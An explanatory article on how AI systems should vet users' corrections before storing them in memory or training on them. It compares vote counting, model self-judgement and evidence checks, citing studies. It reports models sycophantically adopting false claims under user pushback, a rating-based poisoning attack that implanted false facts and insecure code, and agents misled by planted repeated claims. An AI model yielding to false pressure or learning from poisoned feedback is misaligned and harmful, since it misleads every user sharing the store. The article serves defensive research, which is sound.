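# Requiring evidence before an AI model accepts a user's correction

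## What does it mean to check a user's correction before a model learns it?

Language models make factual mistakes, and users often correct them. The company running the system can store these corrections in a memory that outlasts the conversation or add them to the training data for the next model. This is useful when the user is right, but a wrong correction replaces a true answer with a false one, and if many people share the same memory, all of them may get the false answer. One remedy is to require evidence, so that the system accepts a correction only when something besides the user's word supports it.

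An astronaut on the Moon couldn't see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, because the wall is only a few metres wide and the Moon is some 384,000 kilometres away, but many people think otherwise. Suppose pupils at a group of schools share an assistant that saves notes on what they tell it. One pupil asks about the wall, gets the right answer and replies, "That's wrong, you can see it from the Moon." The assistant saves this as a fact and repeats it to the next pupils who ask. Before long several pupils have sent in the same claim, some of whom got it from the assistant. A system that counted votes would rate the note as well confirmed, although nobody had looked anything up.

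The pupil's reply is a *correction*, a user's statement that something the model said is false, usually with a replacement claim. The notes are a *shared store*, a memory or knowledge base that the system uses to answer many users. A *write policy* is the rule that determines what a deployed system stores or trains on. An *evidence gate* is a write policy that accepts a correction only if evidence for it passes a check.

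A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), puts the write step into symbols. If $M_t$ is the memory at step $t$, the next memory is

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the incoming message, $a_t$ the system's action, $o_t$ the feedback from its environment and $r_t$ any signal that works like a reward. The function $U$ does more than append. In a well-designed system it also merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. The write policy sits inside $U$: for a correction $c$, a bare-bones evidence gate adds $c$ to $M_t$ when the check succeeds and leaves $M_t$ alone when it fails. Since the memory shapes later actions, and those actions shape later writes, the survey warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

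A write policy need not check anything. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that MemGPT, a memory design from 2023, has no explicit mechanism for verifying a fact before storing it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a system that screens facts before storing them by querying the same model several times and averaging its support for each fact. This is not an evidence gate, because it uses no information from outside the model. Both works concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and keep notes as they go. Much of the best evidence on write policies comes from agents that share a memory, and it doesn't automatically apply to corrections from human users.

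### When the user is the authority

Users rarely label their corrections as such. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. They took their categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which distinguishes telling the model that it was wrong from telling it so and also supplying the fix. A gate can check the claim in a supplied fix, whereas a bare "no, that's not right" only indicates where an error might be.

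Feedback was very common in the conversations from WildChat, a collection from people using a free GPT service for everyday tasks. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. But these counts include rephrased requests and appeals for more detail, so they do not show how often users dispute a fact or how often they are mistaken when they do. A system also has to detect feedback before it can check it, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 35.9% of the feedback messages in the fully labelled conversations.

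Whether a correction needs evidence depends more on its subject than on its wording. If a user says "I moved to Leeds", the user is the authority, and asking for a tenancy agreement would be absurd. "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon" is a claim about the world, so the user's word is only one piece of evidence. It may not be independent evidence either, because the user may have read the claim in the same place as everyone else.

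In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) apply a similar distinction at a different step, when selecting which stored memories a model sees as it answers. Their system first judges whether the answer concerns the user, a third party or the world. It then keeps a current preference of uncertain status as supporting context but excludes an unverified fact of uncertain status. One of their two designs also splits memories that contain both kinds of content. For example, "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" contains a preference, which the speaker can vouch for, and a claim about batteries, which the speaker may well have wrong. A write policy could split corrections in the same way, so that "I moved to Leeds, the biggest city in England" should change only the user's address.

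### The four places a correction can land

A correction has the most limited effect when it applies only to the current conversation. In a survey in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of respondents said they correct a chat system by sending a follow-up message, 35.3% by editing an earlier message and 23.5% by starting again. Every figure is a multiple of one seventeenth, so there were probably only 17 respondents. A wrong correction here misleads one person during one chat, and that person can undo it by sending another message or starting again.

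The next place a correction can be stored is one user's memory, which carries over from chat to chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes how Claude adds topics to memory during a chat and lets users edit or delete each one. It presents the carryover as a benefit, since someone who corrects a company's old name once gets the right name from then on. A mistaken correction also carries over, so it can affect every later conversation, though still only for that user.

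Undoing such an edit can take more than one deletion. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, users can tell ChatGPT that a remembered detail is wrong, or edit it where the controls allow. To remove it fully, they must delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and clear it from any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

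When people share a model's memory, one person's mistaken correction can affect the others. Claude Tag, a product in public beta, lets colleagues call on Claude in their workplace chat channels. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, anyone in a channel can save, read and correct its memory by talking to Claude there, and whatever Claude saves from public channels is available across the workspace. In private channels, Claude can read that shared memory but cannot write to it. So a mistaken correction from someone in the data team can appear in an answer to someone in analytics who never saw the exchange. Any member of the channel can tell Claude to update or forget the entry. Administrators can view the memory files, but only an owner of the organisation's account can edit or delete them directly.

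Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* describes Claude as learning from a channel's history and corrections. The guide includes no check on whether a correction is true. That is reasonable for much of what teams save, such as "reports go out as tables," because the team gets to decide how its reports are formatted. But a team can be wrong about a factual claim, and the guide doesn't treat those corrections differently.

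In Liu and Ding's tests, a false stored claim usually misled the model even when the question came with evidence against it. On 300 benchmark questions, the claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases when the system pasted in memories word for word, and in 82 to 85% when it filtered or relabelled them first. With no memory, the rate was zero. These were test memories, not corrections from live users, and another model graded the answers, with no human check on this part of the benchmark. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason to stop false claims before they enter the store.

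The last place a correction can be stored is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to everyone. An error there can reach every user of the new version. Users can't delete it themselves, so the operator has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. In experiments on models with 7 billion parameters, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on user feedback can change the facts a model states, not just its tone.

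In August 2022, Meta AI opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, in an early public attempt to learn from users. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches on visitors' conversations and ratings. Some visitors misled it on purpose. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classified about 30% of participants as adversarial, but their classifier looked for hostile or toxic messages, not false corrections.

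Some AI companies say they may train models on user feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026), when a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. By default, it does not train on content from business customers. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (June 2026), when a user rates a conversation in Claude's consumer products, Anthropic stores it for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. A thumbs down is not itself a correction, but the conversation may well contain one. Neither company explains in these articles how it sorts true corrections from false ones.

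Users don't fully control how their corrections are used. Someone who types a correction into a chat and then clicks thumbs down may only want to fix that chat, but they also give the company possible training material. It is unclear how much such material helps. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. The trained model did better on short benchmark questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

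### What students asked SAMI to change

SAMI is a social agent that Georgia Tech has run for ten semesters in its online master's programme in computer science, with more than 11,000 users. It reads the posts in which students introduce themselves, uses ChatGPT to extract their hobbies, locations and academic interests, and stores these in a knowledge graph (a database of people and things and the links between them). It then recommends classmates with whom each student has something in common. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) report in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* that students often asked for changes to what SAMI had stored about them, because it was wrong or because their lives had changed.

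Kim and colleagues sorted 32 issues from these deployments by type. In some cases, SAMI invented a detail, such as Atlanta as the home of a student who had never mentioned the city. In others, it missed a hobby or mistook a former home in New York for a current one. Other requests reflected a change in the student's life, such as a move from Chicago to Seattle, and involved no mistake by SAMI. The issues also included bad matches and garbled recommendation messages, which the developers fixed by rewriting software. They could not fix errors in extracting students' details that way because those came from ChatGPT, and these errors remained unresolved in the deployed system.

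The team designed a way for SAMI to revise its own records. When a student posts a complaint, the system extracts the disputed details and compares the complaint with descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find the step that went wrong. If no task matches closely enough, it stops. Otherwise, it fetches the student's stored data and original post, and ChatGPT classifies the problem as an invention, an omission, a misreading or a simple update. The system then runs a ready-made function for that task, changes the student's record and explains to the student what it did.

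The team tested the design on 20 cases it built from real student data. The design changed the record correctly in 18 cases and got everything right, including the diagnosis, in 15. Most of the failures came from terse feedback like students actually write, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary test with more detailed complaints, all 20 cases succeeded. The team planned to introduce the design in a course of more than 500 students in spring 2026.

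This is real evidence that people want to correct what a deployed system has stored, and weaker evidence that a system can make the changes reliably. It is almost no evidence about refusing a correction, because the team had planted the error or written the update themselves in all 20 cases, so every complaint was justified. SAMI can also accept corrections with little checking because, although its knowledge graph serves everybody, each student's feedback changes only that student's record, on matters where the student is nearly always the authority. A false entry might produce a few odd introductions. The pupil's correction about the Great Wall, however, would change the answer for all the other pupils, on a question where being sincere doesn't make the pupil right.

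### Three kinds of evidence

An evidence gate can check a correction about the world in three ways. It can ask the user for a source and test whether the source's text supports the claim. It can run its own search and compare the correction with the results. Or it can pass the correction to a *verifier model*, which judges whether the system should accept it.

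## Why not count votes, or let the model judge for itself?

Checking evidence takes time and money. A company could instead wait until enough users have sent in the same correction, on the theory that many people are less likely to be wrong than one. Or it could let the model decide, using the information it already has. Either approach can work, but vote counting fails on popular misconceptions, and the model's judgement fails when a user keeps pushing or when that information is wrong.

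### More voters can make a wrong answer more likely

Suppose 40% of the pupils who share the assistant know that nobody could see the Great Wall from the Moon, and the other 60% believe the myth. If the company asks one pupil at random, it has a 40% chance of getting the right answer. If it asks 11 and goes with the majority, the chance falls to about 25%. With 101 pupils it is about 2%:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{101-k} \approx 0.02$$

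The sum adds the chances of every outcome in which at least 51 of the 101 pupils are right. On average about 40 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 51 or more is rare. Adding voters makes a correct majority even rarer, because a larger sample more reliably reflects what most people believe, and most of these pupils believe the myth.

The same arithmetic favours voting when people are usually right. If each pupil had a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785, and it remains a standard argument for trusting majorities. But a company that counts votes doesn't know whether its users are more likely to be right than wrong on a given question.

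Corrections are also a skewed sample of opinion, because people send them only when they disagree with the model. If the model was right, everyone who disputes its answer is wrong. Say 1,000 pupils read the true answer about the wall and 5% object, so the company receives 50 corrections. A rule that accepts any claim after 20 matching corrections would reject the true answer, even though 95% of readers did not dispute it. The company could count silence as agreement, but many of the silent pupils may not have read the answer closely.

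### A thousand votes can be worth ten

The calculation for 101 pupils assumed that they made up their minds independently. In practice, many of them will have read the myth in the same book or heard it from the same teacher. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, $r$, which is 0 when two people's answers are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If every pair of voters has the same correlation, $n$ votes carry about as much information as

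$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of the average vote, which measures how much that average would change if the company polled a different group. With independent voters, the variance shrinks in proportion to $n$. Correlation makes it larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$, so a smaller number of independent votes would give an equally steady average.

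With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 votes count as about 10 independent votes (1,000 / 100.9). The first 100 already count as about 9, and the total never exceeds $1/r$, which here is 10. Correlation makes the majority less reliable even when users are usually right. If 1,000 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is almost certainly correct when they vote independently, but only about three times in four when their votes have a correlation of 0.1.

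The company can't easily tell whether the senders of a thousand matching messages reached their view separately or copied it, because the messages look the same either way. The messages can also become more correlated over time, as more pupils pick up the claim from the assistant and send it back as further votes.

Repetition has a similar effect on AI agents. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents arranged a meeting through shared message boards while hostile agents posted the false claim that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers asked agents again in 220 cases where they had accepted the claim. When the agents could see the whole conversation, 58% of their answers were still false. Deleting the message that seemed to matter most reduced this only to 50%, because other copies remained.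 Deleting the set of repeated claims that the researchers' method had picked out reduced it to 2%, while deleting the same number of messages at random reduced it to 41%.

The researchers chose cases in which the agents had already gone wrong, so the 58% doesn't measure how often agents believe repeated claims in general. The study also involved no human users. Still, the extra copies were enough to make the false answer persist, even though they added no new information about the participant's travel plans.

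### When votes do help

Votes are good evidence when people have seen something for themselves. If 30 customers separately report that a shop has closed, each has probably gone there. One may have gone to the wrong branch and another on a public holiday, but they're unlikely to all have made the same mistake. Votes can also settle matters that are up to the group.

A company can also use votes to decide what to check first. Fifty objections to one answer are a good reason to check it before an answer that nobody has questioned. If the objections turn out to be based on a myth, the company has wasted one check, and the stored answer stays as it was.

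### How one person's ratings can outweigh the crowd's

A thumbs up is also a vote, and a company that trains on ratings may expect its honest users to outvote anyone who abuses the ratings. Hillel and colleagues tested this on small models. They simulated an attacker with no special access, who could write messages and rate the model's replies but couldn't write the replies. In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Most of the published results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model from 2023.

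Before the attack, the model picked a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice trials. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For invented financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company relying on such a test would not have noticed anything wrong.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. When the researchers mixed 100 of the attacker's examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. According to the researchers, the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them. If each rating is treated as a vote, the attacker won because almost nobody else had voted on that question.

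The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer open questions in its own words. Asked about the animal or the news, it generally answered from what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the false content appeared in only 16% of open answers. Insecure code was easier to implant, appearing in 60% of open answers in the standard set-up. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing a fact it has learned.

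A few hundred ratings can change which of two statements a small model prefers, but they are far too few to make it reliably state a falsehood unprompted. Commercial systems may also have protections that the researchers couldn't test, such as a limit on how many ratings each account can contribute. Such a limit would not protect against a sincere mistake that thousands of people share.

### Models don't always challenge what they know to be false

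Today's models don't always object when a user makes a statement they can recognise as false, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Letting them turn down bad corrections themselves is therefore not enough.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured this gap in seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Sometimes they asked the model directly whether a statement was true. In other prompts, a student studying for an exam asked for search terms related to it, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Most models objected to the false statements less often when replying to these requests than when asked directly, although two Qwen 3.5 models showed little difference. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to the requests contained some objection.

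The models also objected less when the user credited the statement to a textbook than when the user credited it to a friend. They had only the user's mention of a textbook, which is easy to type and may be an honest mistake. Objecting less would make sense if they could see the book itself, since textbooks are right more often than friends. To avoid this error, a gate that requires a source has to check what the source says.

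Even when the models objected, the objection was easy to miss. Replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three of them. In 29.4% of replies, the model mixed it with praise or agreement. The researchers showed a selection of replies to 300 crowdworkers. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading an explicit refutation, and 28.7% of the time after a more indirect objection. A user who misses the objection may well submit the claim again, and a system that takes notes automatically might save the claim without the objection.

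The users in these prompts mentioned a false statement in passing. Models might behave differently when a user tells them outright that they're wrong, so tests of direct disagreement are closer to what a write policy has to handle.

### What happens when users insist

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, includes a test of how 15 models respond when users dispute correct answers about climate science. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered straightforward questions correctly about 90% of the time, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the answers. Every model eventually accepted some false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

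News reports disagree about another finding. Hindustan Times, in *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, reports that models abandoned the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. If that were true of all correct answers, fewer than a fifth would have stayed correct, but the reported fall in accuracy is much smaller. The IBTimes UK version fits better. It reports that eight in ten switches to a wrong answer happened at the first mild objection. So the models stood by most of their correct answers, but when they did give way, a mild objection was usually enough.

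Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in a study in *Scientific Reports*. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated some of them up to 50 times. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. Under repetition, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 0.08%.

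All seven models are old by now. The list in Kelley's University of Arizona news article, *Study*, also includes GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, the newest of which came out in January 2025. Models are unlikely to have become so much easier to mislead since then, so the two studies probably differ because they tested different kinds of claims. Hardly anyone needs evidence to reject a five-sided square, while the climate test included fabrications that sounded plausible. All seven older models were also more vulnerable on obscure topics. This weakens the case for letting a model judge for itself, because users' corrections are more likely to concern obscure details than the number of sides on a square.

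Persuasion on harder questions can do more damage than bare repetition. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) tested models in long conversations where someone argued for wrong answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. Under this pressure, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answered only 27.32% of the questions correctly. It would probably have made some of these errors anyway, since models also make mistakes on this test without such pressure.

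A model can also accept a claim after judging it false. In Stuff (2026), a model wrote true and false statements about a subject such as a film, then checked them in a separate conversation. When the researchers confronted it with its own false statements, it sometimes accepted ones it had just rejected.

### The model often recovers, but a stored note would not

A model that gives way in an argument may still have access to the right answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a model gives way in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in two different wordings, to make sure it had access to the fact. A simulated user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority.

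Eight small open models (1 to 9 billion parameters) adopted the wrong answer in 52% to 96% of these cases. When the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation, the models answered correctly 79% to 98% of the time. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, which recovered in 8% of cases with the argument still in the conversation and 89% in a fresh one. The wording of the final question differed between those two tests. A smaller comparison with identical wording found recovery in 16 of 46 cases with the argument present and 42 of 46 without it.

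Some models recovered without a fresh start. When the researchers tested six larger models, they recorded 87 cases in which a model adopted the wrong answer, but the change was usually temporary. The models returned to the right answer in 79 of those cases with the argument still in view and in 75 without it.

A write policy that saves whatever the model agreed to at the end of the argument can turn such a concession into a lasting error. The false answer goes into the shared store, so starting a new conversation no longer gets rid of it, and other users may receive it without having argued for anything.

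One easy improvement is to have the model judge the correction in a new conversation, using a direct question and leaving out the user's insistence and claims of authority. Results from *Pushback in a Haystack* and from Dutta and colleagues both suggest that this would stop many false corrections, but it won't help if the model never knew the right answer.

### Refusing a user who is right

A model's own judgement is least reliable where a correction would be most useful, because it judges the correction using the same knowledge that produced the mistake. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. If a pupil said that the capital is called Astana, a model trained only on text written before the second change could reject the correction because it had learned that Astana was the old name. It would be just as sure in a fresh conversation.

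A test that contains only false claims can't detect this failure, because a model that rejected every correction would get a perfect score. A fair test also needs true corrections, so that it can report both the *true acceptance rate* (the share of true claims the model accepts) and the *false acceptance rate* (the share of false claims it accepts). Tan and colleagues built a similar test, with some conversations meant to mislead the model and others meant to correct it.

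Making a model more suspicious can lead it to reject more true statements as well as more false ones. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute". The models then objected to more false statements, and in English some of them did so as often as when asked directly whether a statement was true. But some of the gains came with more objections to true statements.

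Looking up the capital of Kazakhstan would settle the pupil's correction, because current sources give the name as Astana. The model would still have to interpret what it found, which is a separate skill. The UNESCO report's researchers asked models whether new evidence supported or contradicted established claims about the climate, and even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time.

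## How does an evidence gate decide, step by step?

An evidence gate identifies the user's claim, looks for evidence for and against it, and only then decides whether to store it. Most published systems cover only some of these steps, and researchers have tested most of them on AI agents rather than on human users' corrections.

Two invented corrections to the assistant that the group of schools shares show what each step does. In one, the pupil who disputes the answer about the Great Wall adds a link to a travel blog. In the other, the assistant tells a teacher planning a trip that the Harbour Museum is closed on Mondays, and the teacher replies, "No, they open on Mondays now." The museum changed its hours on 1 September, so the teacher is right, but the reply includes no source.

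### From a message to a claim

A model has to combine the user's reply with the question before it and write a claim that makes sense outside the chat. The gate can't look up "you can see it from the Moon" without knowing what "it" is, so the model might write "A person on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye." The teacher's reply becomes "The Harbour Museum is open on Mondays", along with the date of the message, since opening hours change.

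*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes FLARE, a system that gives a model the user's question and feedback and asks for one short factual statement. The model leaves the statement blank if the feedback is irrelevant or doesn't answer the question. FLARE updates its knowledge base directly with these statements, whereas an evidence gate would check them first.

Many messages contain no usable claim. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied real users' feedback on two assistants that answer support questions for businesses. In a sample of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42.3% of those about the chat assistant had enough detail to write a reusable fact, compared with 21.5% of those about the assistant that reads support tickets.

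Some vague complaints can still lead to a claim. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a category of complaints that point to the error without giving the right answer. For these, the gate can have the model ask the user what the answer should be.

The gate then has to work out who could confirm the claim. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) point out in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* that the topic alone isn't enough to determine this. A restaurant's opening hours and a user's preferred meeting time both concern time, but the user is an authority only on the second. Both invented corrections are about the world, so the gate needs outside evidence.

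Next, the gate looks up what the store already holds on the subject. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model label each incoming fact as a duplicate, an addition to an existing fact, a contradiction or something new. If the incoming fact contradicts an old one, the system replaces the old one. This may suit notes on a project, where the latest decision counts, but it would let the pupil overwrite the right answer about the wall. An evidence gate should treat a contradiction as a reason to look for evidence.

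Software can also detect contradictions by comparing words. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two notes count as being about the same thing if their subjects score at least 0.6. Notes about the same thing conflict if they come from different sources and their values score below 0.8.

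"Harbour Museum opening days" and "Harbour Museum days open" share three of five distinct words, which gives a score of exactly 0.6. The values "closed Mondays" and "open Mondays" share only one of three, so the notes conflict. But "Harbour Museum hours" shares only two of five words with the first phrase, so a gate relying on this method would miss a conflict with a note filed under that name.

### Why a search in the user's words tends to agree

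The gate can now open the pupil's blog. It also needs to run its own search, because the blog covers only one side and the teacher cited no sources.

Search engines rank pages partly by how well they match the query. If the query assumes that the user is right, pages that make the same assumption tend to match best. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) lists questions with assumptions built in, such as "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" As a search query, this would favour pages about China over pages about California, where the cookies may have originated. The problem is smaller for famous myths, because pages that debunk them use the same words, but an obscure false claim may have no such pages.

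Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured what happens when an AI agent starts its search from a user's wrong guess. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so models couldn't answer from memory. Each model could run a search or open a document up to eight times in total. When the prompt included a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and its searches became 41 points less likely to find any evidence for the right answer.

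Other models went wrong after the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 found evidence for the right answer as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 15 points. Three other Claude models, including Opus 5, showed no loss. The tests used simulated users and very short documents, so the numbers may not carry over to real corrections. But they show that designers need to test a gate's search separately from its final verdict.

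Nine of the ten models also adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first in the results. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the result supports collecting documents from both sides and giving them to the verifier model together. Telling agents to open more opposing documents did not reliably help, because some opened more and became less accurate.

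Human reviewers can have a similar problem. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites research in which people were less likely to answer correctly when their search results leaned towards wrong information.

Leaving out the word "Mondays" gives a more neutral query for the museum, "Harbour Museum opening hours". In the invented example, this query returns the museum's own page, a tourist site that has copied the new hours, and an older listing that still gives Monday as a closing day. For the wall, the gate searches for evidence both that people can see it from the Moon and that they can't. It finds more travel blogs, but also an encyclopedia article explaining that the wall is far too narrow to see from there.

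### What a support check can establish

A support check tests whether a source states or implies the claim. The pupil's blog passes because it states that the wall is visible from the Moon. This shows that the pupil represented the blog correctly, but not that the blog is right.

Cui and colleagues' system, MemTxn, checks support by matching words. It accepts a proposed entry $q$ when

$$\text{Support}(q) = F(q) \wedge Q(e, D) \wedge [\,T(v) \preceq T(e)\,]$$

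holds. Here $F(q)$ means that the entry has all its required fields, and $Q(e,D)$ means that the quoted passage $e$ really appears in the source $D$. The last part requires the words of the proposed value $v$ to appear in the passage in the same order, although other words may come between them. The symbol $\wedge$ means that all three conditions must hold.

This rule catches a value that contains a word missing from the passage, such as "60-day returns" where the source has "30-day returns". But "not open on Mondays" contains "open" and "Mondays" in the right order, so a false claim that the museum is open on Mondays would pass. The same claim would fail even when true if the museum's page read "From 1 September we are open seven days a week", because the word "Mondays" never appears.

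Cui and colleagues report that the rule classified all 239 test proposals correctly. They made the false proposals by adding a negation, reordering words or using words that weren't in the source, so the test didn't cover a proposal that drops a "not". They also state that the rule doesn't establish whether the source is true.

A model can infer that seven days a week includes Monday. *ConsistencyGate*, which fetches no outside source, has a model judge support by rating from 0 to 1 how strongly some context $c$ supports a candidate fact $m$. The score is the average of $K$ such ratings $s_k$:

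$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The system stores the fact if the average rating reaches a threshold. The recommended settings are five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.68, so the system would not store that fact. In a faster version, the system asks the model one yes-or-no question and uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

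The method is meant to stop an agent from misrecording what it has read, such as noting that Alice graduated in 2015 when the text gives 2012. For a user's correction, the result depends on the context the system supplies. If it supplies the user's own message, the pupil's and the teacher's corrections would probably both pass, because each message states the claim being checked. If it supplies existing notes, as in the tests on real conversations, the teacher's true correction would probably fail, because those notes list the museum as closed on Mondays. Asking five times wouldn't fix either problem.

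### Source type, date and independence

The blog passes the support check, so the gate needs another test to screen it out. A *source-type rule* accepts a claim when a source of an approved kind supports it and nothing contradicts it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule on AI agents that share a memory store. This version requires fresh support from an authoritative source and abstains while a contradiction remains unresolved. The museum is an authority on its own opening hours, but a travel blogger is not one on what people can see from the Moon.

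The old listing contradicts the museum's page, but its date resolves the conflict, because the listing was correct until the museum changed its hours. The gate should use dates this way only for things that can change. The wall's width hasn't changed, so the gate shouldn't favor the pupil's blog post over the encyclopedia article even if the post is newer.

When notes conflict, MemTxn picks the latest one. Cui and colleagues limit this rule to settings where the latest version is supposed to count. In one of their examples, an earlier note lists the French film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France and a later one lists it as Malaysia. The rule picks Malaysia, which would be a bad result for a gate meant to protect facts about the world.

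An *independence rule* requires at least two supporting sources that are not copies of one another. If the pupil had cited three blogs with the same paragraph about the wall, the gate would count them as one source. But the rule would also hold back the teacher's correction, because the tourist site copied its hours from the museum. A second source would add little here, because any other source would also have to get the hours from the museum. The rule makes more sense for claims with no single authoritative source.

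A gate should also record how strong the evidence is on each side. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agent memory that estimates the support for the new claim, the support for the stored one, and the difference between them. The difference is zero whether both sides score 0.9, meaning good sources disagree, or both score 0.1, meaning there is hardly any evidence. Asking the user for a source would be an obvious next step only in the second case.

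### The four possible actions

In the benchmark on shared agent memory, a gate can accept a claim, ask for evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only an accepted claim changes the shared store. The same actions work for users' corrections, where keeping a claim private means limiting it to the user who made it.

The gate should *accept* a correction when a suitable source supports the claim and no good evidence against it remains. The teacher's correction qualifies because the museum's own page supports it.

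The gate should *ask for evidence* when someone could check the claim but the gate hasn't found enough evidence to decide. If the museum's website were down, the assistant could ask the teacher for a link or a photo of the notice on the door. Until it had that evidence, the assistant would keep the stored answer, perhaps with a warning that the hours may have changed.

The gate should *keep a claim to this user* when the user is the authority, as with a preference or a new address. It should not do this with a claim about the world that has failed the check. One of the benchmark's voting rules keeps a claim private when contradictions outnumber supporting sources. Under that rule, the schools' assistant would keep telling the pupil that the wall is visible from the Moon.

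The gate should *abstain*, and write nothing, when the evidence is against the claim or good sources disagree. It should abstain on the pupil's correction, but the assistant can still explain to the pupil why it is keeping its answer.

Xiao and colleagues divide this last action in two. Their system can reject a claim and record the rejection, or defer it and keep it on a list of pending claims. Neither changes the accepted facts, but the system can reconsider a deferred claim when new evidence arrives. A gate could reject the claim about the wall and defer a rumour that the museum will soon close on Tuesdays.

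*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* tested how well models make a similar choice, but in assistants for single users, not in shared stores. Each model was given a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a new situation in which it might matter. The model could store it permanently, use it only for now, check an outside source or ask the user. The test therefore measured decisions at the time of reuse, when a model has more context about why the information matters than a gate has when a correction arrives.

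On 70 written scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right action 81.4% of the time when the prompt gave only short definitions of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 62.9% to 85.7% when the prompt added five rules for choosing. The scenarios fell into seven categories, and always picking the most common right action in each category would have scored 80%, so this regularity may have raised the models' scores.

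The models were better at recognising when to check a source than when to ask the user. With the rules, Sonnet identified all 18 cases that required checking a source but only 8 of the 12 that required asking the user. Without the rules, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, identified none of those 12 and chose to store the information permanently in seven of them. All 12 combinations of model and prompt showed this gap, but it was statistically significant in only three, all with small open models.

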